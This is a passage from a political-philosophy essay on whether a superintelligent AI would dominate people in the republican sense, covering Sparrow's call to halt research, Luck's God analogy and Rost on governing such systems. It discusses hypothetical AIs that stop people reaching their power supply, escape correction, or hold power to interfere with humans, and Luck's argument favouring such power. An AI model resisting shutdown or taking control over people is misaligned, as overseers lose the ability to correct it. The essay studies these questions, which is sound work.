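Kolodny's restriction concerns who can stand above another person in a hierarchy. Failing it doesn't make the machine a natural limit, since companies and states fail it too. If Pettit is right about domination, the villagers have the same kind of complaint about the machine as they would have about a company that could close their bridge at will. Their complaint is less serious than a slave's if Kolodny is right that inferiority to another person is the more serious evil, though they may be in much greater danger than the slave.

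### The people who built it

A third answer is that the responsible agents are the machine's makers, who gave it a goal that left people out and connected it to factories. On the responsibility view, the woman's case against them may be much like her case against a quarry owner who ignored his engineer. The makers may be a company or a government, both of which Pettit counts as agents.

This answer is clearly right as long as the makers can stop the system or change its goals. The system is then to them roughly what the saw is to the neighbour. If it takes the bridge and they let it continue, they are using it to interfere with the villagers, or at least knowingly allowing it to interfere. If no law or vote restrains the makers, they dominate the villagers even while the bridge is standing. Kolodny can accept most of this too, because the villagers may stand below the particular people who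 give the system its instructions.

A system that had never registered that people exist wouldn't know it could interfere with them, and perhaps nobody could call it negligent for not finding out. But its makers could have found out, and if they released a machine that collects steel without asking whose steel it would collect, their interference is at least culpable, whatever we decide about the machine.

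It works less well once the makers have lost control. One way to find out who dominates the woman is to ask whose change of mind would change what she can do. While the makers can still give orders, she has reason to write to them. Afterwards, the bridge would be no safer even if they regretted everything and wished her well. They are to blame for her situation, but she is no longer in their power, and if she is in anyone's, it is the system's.

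Blaming the makers is therefore compatible with saying that the system dominates people. A king who appoints a governor over a distant province may be responsible for everything that follows, but if the governor stops obeying him and rules as he likes, the governor dominates the province. The two claims conflict only if the system isn't an agent. In that case, the makers have done something closer to breaching a dam above a village. Whoever breaches the dam interferes with the villagers by releasing water that can't be called back, but the water is only a hazard and doesn't dominate anyone.

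The makers may also not be responsible, perhaps because no one could have foreseen what the system would do, or because so many people contributed a small part that none of them is responsible for the result. On the responsibility view, the woman would then be unable to leave the valley but not unfree to leave it, unless somebody else had a duty to help her. Yet the system might be watching the bridge, comparing prices and stopping anyone who came near its power supply. Anyone who thinks the woman is unfree when a human owner does these things will find it hard to accept that she is not unfree when the system does them.

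Pettit distinguishes powers that agents already have from powers that might arise, and this affects when each complaint begins. Before anybody builds the system, the villagers are only at risk from it. Now suppose a company has the finished machine, knows what it would do and may switch it on whenever it chooses. The company can already decide whether the woman will have a bridge next year. If nobody can make it leave the machine off, it dominates her now, even if it never switches the machine on.

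## What depends on calling the power domination

Suppose the company switches on its machine and everyone in the valley survives. The villagers may lose their bridge whether they call the machine a dominating agent or a hazard like any other. Comparing three valleys helps show whether the choice of label matters to anyone but philosophers.

In the first valley, an indifferent superintelligence has taken the bridges, the power lines and most of the farmland, and it could take the rest. In the second, a superintelligence with the same power is friendly. It has taken nothing, and it has cured diseases and built roads, so people can do more than ever before. The third valley has no superintelligence, but a volcano has buried the land in ash and blocked exactly the options that people lost in the first.

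### Three valleys compared

The table assumes that an obstacle counts in the same way whether a machine or a person puts it there.

| | Indifferent superintelligence | Friendly superintelligence | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican view | Unfree, through interference and domination | Unfree, through domination alone | Unable to do many things, but not unfree |
| All-obstacles view | Unfree to do whatever it has blocked | Freer than before | As unfree as under the indifferent machine |
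| Responsibility view | Unfree, if the machine or its makers are responsible | Not unfree, since it has blocked nothing | Not unfree, unless somebody had a duty to clear the ash |
| Probability view | Much less free | Hardly less free, if interference is very unlikely | No loss of social freedom, or a large loss if natural obstacles count |

The indifferent machine and the volcano remove the same options, so an all-obstacles theorist has no reason to treat them differently, but republicans do. In *Sommario per punti*, his point-by-point summary of *Republicanism* in the book's Italian edition, Pettit (2000) distinguishes the intensity of people's non-domination from its extent. Dominating agents reduce its intensity and so deprive people of freedom, whereas natural, cultural and legal limits reduce its extent, which makes people less free without depriving them of freedom.

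Pettit adds that several considerations favour intensity over extent. The friendly machine reduces the intensity of non-domination in every choice people make, while the volcano only leaves them with fewer choices. A government that always put intensity first would therefore try to remove the machine before it cleared the ash. Most people would rather live with the machine than under the ash, so republicans should probably treat intensity as a priority that other goods can outweigh.

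The sharpest disagreement is about the friendly machine, which only republicans say makes people unfree. Carter denies that uncontrolled power by itself makes anyone unfree, but he considers two reasons why his judgements about freedom might usually match those of republicans. Domination and the loss of freedom as he defines it might ultimately be the same thing, or they might be different but tend to occur together.

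A friendly superintelligence would have enormous power over people but would almost certainly never use it against them. Human masters are hardly ever like this, because they change their minds, run short of money and die. Carter and Shnayderman could therefore dismiss as wildly unrealistic the slave-owner who would almost certainly never interfere. But engineers who want to make a superintelligence friendly are trying to build something very like him. If they succeeded, Carter would have to say that the people in its power were about as free as anyone else, while republicans would have to say that they were not free at all in relation to it.

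### Sparrow's conclusion about research

Sparrow thinks that an unused power is enough to make people unfree. If a superintelligence's friendliness does not restore freedom, he argues, a concern for freedom gives us "strong reason to halt research" that might produce one. He says one might expect people who fear extinction to want AI research banned, like work on chemical or biological weapons. Most of them try to make AI friendly instead, which he calls a distraction. He suspects that money is one reason, because organisations that already have great power over their users fund much of this work. The funding may explain why researchers overlook domination, but it is not evidence that a friendly machine would dominate anyone.

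Sparrow's conclusion depends on the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that someone might soon build a superintelligence. He admits he struggles to form an opinion on whether anyone will. He also allows that the benefits of superintelligence might justify giving up freedom, though they would have to be "spectacular indeed".

Luck explains why so much depends on the best case. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because they will probably get where they want to go. But if a flight's best possible outcome were a hijacking in which everyone was released after a few traumatic days, nobody should board it, whatever the odds of a crash.

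The same point can be put in symbols. Let *B* be how much better than the present a friendly superintelligence would be, *L* how much worse than the present an indifferent one would be, and *p* the chance that an attempt to build a superintelligence produces the friendly kind. The attempt is worth making only if

$$pB > (1-p)L$$

If a friendly superintelligence would be worse than having none, its benefit, *B*, is negative, and no probability of friendliness, *p*, is high enough to justify continuing. If only lost options count, *B* may be large, since the machine could give people abilities that nobody has now. But an indifferent machine would probably kill most people. If that loss, *L*, is 99 times as large as *B*, *p* must be above 99 per cent to justify continuing. An all-obstacles theorist with even modest doubts about the engineers would then join Sparrow in voting to stop. So the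 dispute about domination affects this decision mainly for people who are very confident that a superintelligence would be friendly.

### Luck's reply

To show that Sparrow's argument proves too much, Luck replaces the machine with God.

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. God would dominate us.
4. So we should not want God to exist.

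The conclusion is about whether to want God to exist, and people can want this or not, whatever they believe. Luck thinks that anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of the premises. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God would also be perfectly good, since he would know which action was best and nothing irrational could stop him from doing it. He would be able to intervene in the world even if he never did.

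Luck argues that each of Sparrow's grounds also applies to God. People have no more control over God's benevolence than over a machine's. God might consider everyone's preferences before flooding the world, but nobody could remove him from power if they disliked his decision. People also could not look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow doubts whether a machine with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent. The same doubt should apply to a perfectly good God, who cannot want to do wrong, but few people infer that God is not an agent.

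Luck's own solution is to reject the first premise. He imagines that a friendly superintelligence makes people so rich and decadent that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can act against those interests and stops them. Luck prefers the second, although the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The right sort of dominator would give people what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while the dominator remains able to interfere when interference is right.

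Luck compares this with bringing up children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' power to dominate their children would deprive the children of more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. She concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as they can. Luck adds that preventing a wrong does not always justify interference. Someone should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but perhaps not from scolding a child slightly too harshly.

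In *Super-AI* (2024), Charles Sturt University's announcement of his article, he says that a friendly superintelligence "may well be very bad". He says the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad if the right kind of agent caused that loss, but he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

### How much Luck's reply achieves

The second premise of the argument about God is ambiguous. If it means only that domination is bad in one respect, then God's existence would be bad in one respect, which someone who wants God to exist can accept. To show that we should not want God to exist, the premise has to mean that we should not want a dominating agent to exist whatever else it brings. Sparrow doesn't need the stronger premise, since his "strong reason" to stop the research can be one reason among others. But he also says that a superintelligence would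 be disastrous because it would enslave us, and Luck is right to question whether every form of domination is as bad as that.

Luck's example of the aliens also justifies less power than his machine has. People could want something to stop them from committing mass murder without wanting it to be able to interfere in their marriages, jobs and opinions. Luck might answer that nobody could limit a superintelligence to preventing atrocities. If so, people could not have it prevent atrocities without its also having power over everything else.

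Republicans can also object to the phrase "optimal freedom". Pettit distinguishes the latitude an employer may allow a worker from the liberty she has when the employer cannot interfere. Luck's machine could give people much latitude, but if it could interfere in any choice whenever it judged interference right, every choice would depend on its judgement and none would be free in Pettit's sense. Luck rightly points out that non-domination comes in degrees, but the degree would be very low if the machine could interfere easily and nobody could resist it. The machine seems closer to optimising freedom from interference.

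The comparison with parents is weaker still, because children grow up and courts can remove them from abusive parents. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck finds some support for his view in *Republicanism*, where Pettit worries that his proposals for a republic may be an unattainable wish list. Pettit writes that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a republic. Luck accepts that this may be a rhetorical device, but thinks it works only because such creatures seem more promising than humans as founders of a free state. Pettit's intuition may therefore conflict with Sparrow's.

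The remark does not support so strong a conclusion. A creature that sustains a republic could be a citizen or official who reliably obeys its laws, and nothing in the passage suggests a ruler whom nobody can remove. In his summary of the chapter on controlling officials, Pettit also says that constitutional and democratic institutions would be necessary even if people were as virtuous as angels, because their main purpose is to keep arbitrary will out of government. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent civil servant in such a republic, but the republic would still need checks on its power.

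The analogy with God has limits too. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether God exists. A company that built one would put everyone else under a master they had not chosen, and they could complain about the company as well as the machine. Luck can also take God's goodness for granted because it is part of Swinburne's conception of God, whereas people would have to find out whether a machine was good, perhaps from evidence that the machine could shape. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call Luck's approach highly problematic even if we understand how a superintelligence works, and more so if we don't.

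Luck's other parallel, an advanced and benevolent alien civilisation, avoids some of these difficulties because the aliens are not good by definition. He thinks it would be egregiously self-centred to wish that they did not exist. But a republican could be glad they existed and wish only that they had no power over us. We can take the same view of machines, and prefer one that people can switch off, but it is harder to take this view of God because his power is part of what he is.

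### Checks and shelters

According to Pettit's summary, a society can protect people from domination by giving them equal power or by setting up a legal system that stops them from dominating one another without itself dominating them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the reciprocal power that free people have over those who govern their lives. To protect themselves from a natural danger such as a volcano, people need only shelter, warning or distance.

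The villagers could try both to reduce the risk from an indifferent machine and to gain control over it, but the two remedies can conflict. Suppose the machine will leave their bridge alone if they stay away from its power supply. If the machine is only a hazard, staying away is as sensible as not building houses on the slopes of the volcano, but if it dominates them, staying away means giving up their one chance of controlling it. Republicans might still advise them to stay away to survive, but would count giving up control as a loss even if the risk to the bridge fell to almost nothing.

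Republicans would also care who controlled the switch. If one official could turn the machine off or let it run, and no one could check the official, the villagers would have another master. Someone who counted only lost options would not object to this arrangement if the official were competent and kind.

Many of the usual restraints on powerful people would not work on an indifferent machine. Pettit says that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to keep the rich from using certain powers. Ostracism would matter to a machine that gives people no weight only if it got in the machine's way. In his summary, Pettit recommends two restraints for officials who might be corrupted: sanctions, which reward or punish them, and filters, which select suitable people or options in advance. Engineers could apply a filter by refusing to switch on any machine that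 failed their tests. But if the filter selected for friendliness, people would still have a master, though a kinder one.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) examines a superintelligence with a limited role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions have the legal power to suspend it or end its mandate, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Republicans normally deal with a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate, improving oversight or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this approach "loses its target" when the source of domination is the gap in capability. Legislators can check a central bank because they can change its mandate, but a legal right to override a superintelligence is little use if the machine can stop anyone from exercising it.

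Rost considers several ways a machine might nevertheless accept correction. It might value being corrected, or reason that keeping people's trust would help it govern. Its design might make the constraints impossible to escape, however capable it was, or it might not be capable enough to escape them. On a republican view, only constraints the machine could not escape would free people, since a machine that accepts correction because it wants to still leaves them dependent on what it wants. Rost says nobody has demonstrated a design with inescapable constraints at the relevant level of capability. Building a less capable machine avoids the problem, but that machine would not be the superintelligence Sparrow is worried about.

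Rost traces the difficulty to a lack of "cognitive comparability", meaning that the rulers and the ruled no longer think in similar ways. This plausibly affects how well the ruled can judge when to intervene, but their ability to check the rulers depends more on power than on understanding. Villagers with a switch that always worked could check a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow, though they might use the switch at the wrong time.

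Several superintelligences might also check one another, a possibility that Rost mentions but sets aside for separate treatment. If none of them could take the bridge without the others' help, and together they did not form an agent, Pettit's reply to Simpson suggests that none would dominate the villagers. But machines that can outthink people could presumably agree on a plan, and would then form an agent with power over everyone. Until then, the villagers would rely on a balance of power that they could not influence.

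If no check is possible, the villagers can end the domination once the machine is running only by getting out of its reach. Shelters and stores of food would make them safer but no less dominated. Calling the machine's power domination would therefore matter most before anyone built it. At that stage people face only a risk of domination, so the republican remedy is to make it less likely, much as one would with a natural hazard. But a republican would have a reason to prevent even a machine that everyone knows will be friendly, while someone who treats the machine as a natural hazard would not.

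### Survival and extinction

If our only aim were to minimise domination, extinction would, absurdly, be as good as a perfect republic, because nobody can dominate the dead. Pettit can avoid this result because he wants people to enjoy non-domination, which the dead cannot do. In his summary, he describes non-domination as a social good that exists only where people interact intentionally with one another, and as a value for the state to promote.

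People who live under a friendly superintelligence do not enjoy non-domination in relation to it. If non-domination were all that mattered, we would have no reason to prefer a valley where people live this way to an empty one. Republicans can say that life, health and friendship matter too. We can admit that a slave may have excellent reasons to stay alive without thinking any better of slavery.

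They can also give republican reasons. People in the machine's power could still have laws that stopped husbands from dominating wives and employers from dominating workers, as long as the machine left those laws alone. Their descendants might one day regain control, which nobody could do after extinction. And a machine that killed everyone would interfere with them as completely as possible, since it would remove every option they had.

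The ranking is simpler on the all-obstacles view. People under the friendly machine have more options than people do now, people under the indifferent one have far fewer, and the dead have none. The valley with the indifferent machine therefore contains more freedom than an empty valley, although life there might be too miserable for that freedom to be much comfort.

Sparrow's conclusion about research depends on comparing a world that has a friendly superintelligence with one that has none. Luck notes that the hijacked flight is a bad idea only if the alternatives are no worse. If a rival were about to switch on a machine that would kill everyone, and only a friendly superintelligence could prevent this, refusing to build one would mean extinction. Sparrow does not deny that we should sometimes agree to become an AI's pet, but he thinks we should see the prospect as "threat rather than promise".

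People who accepted a friendly machine for this reason would still have to decide how to live with it. If they thought it dominated them, they would have reason to keep looking for a way to control it or get out of its reach. They would have little reason to disturb a machine that was treating them well if they thought only lost options mattered.
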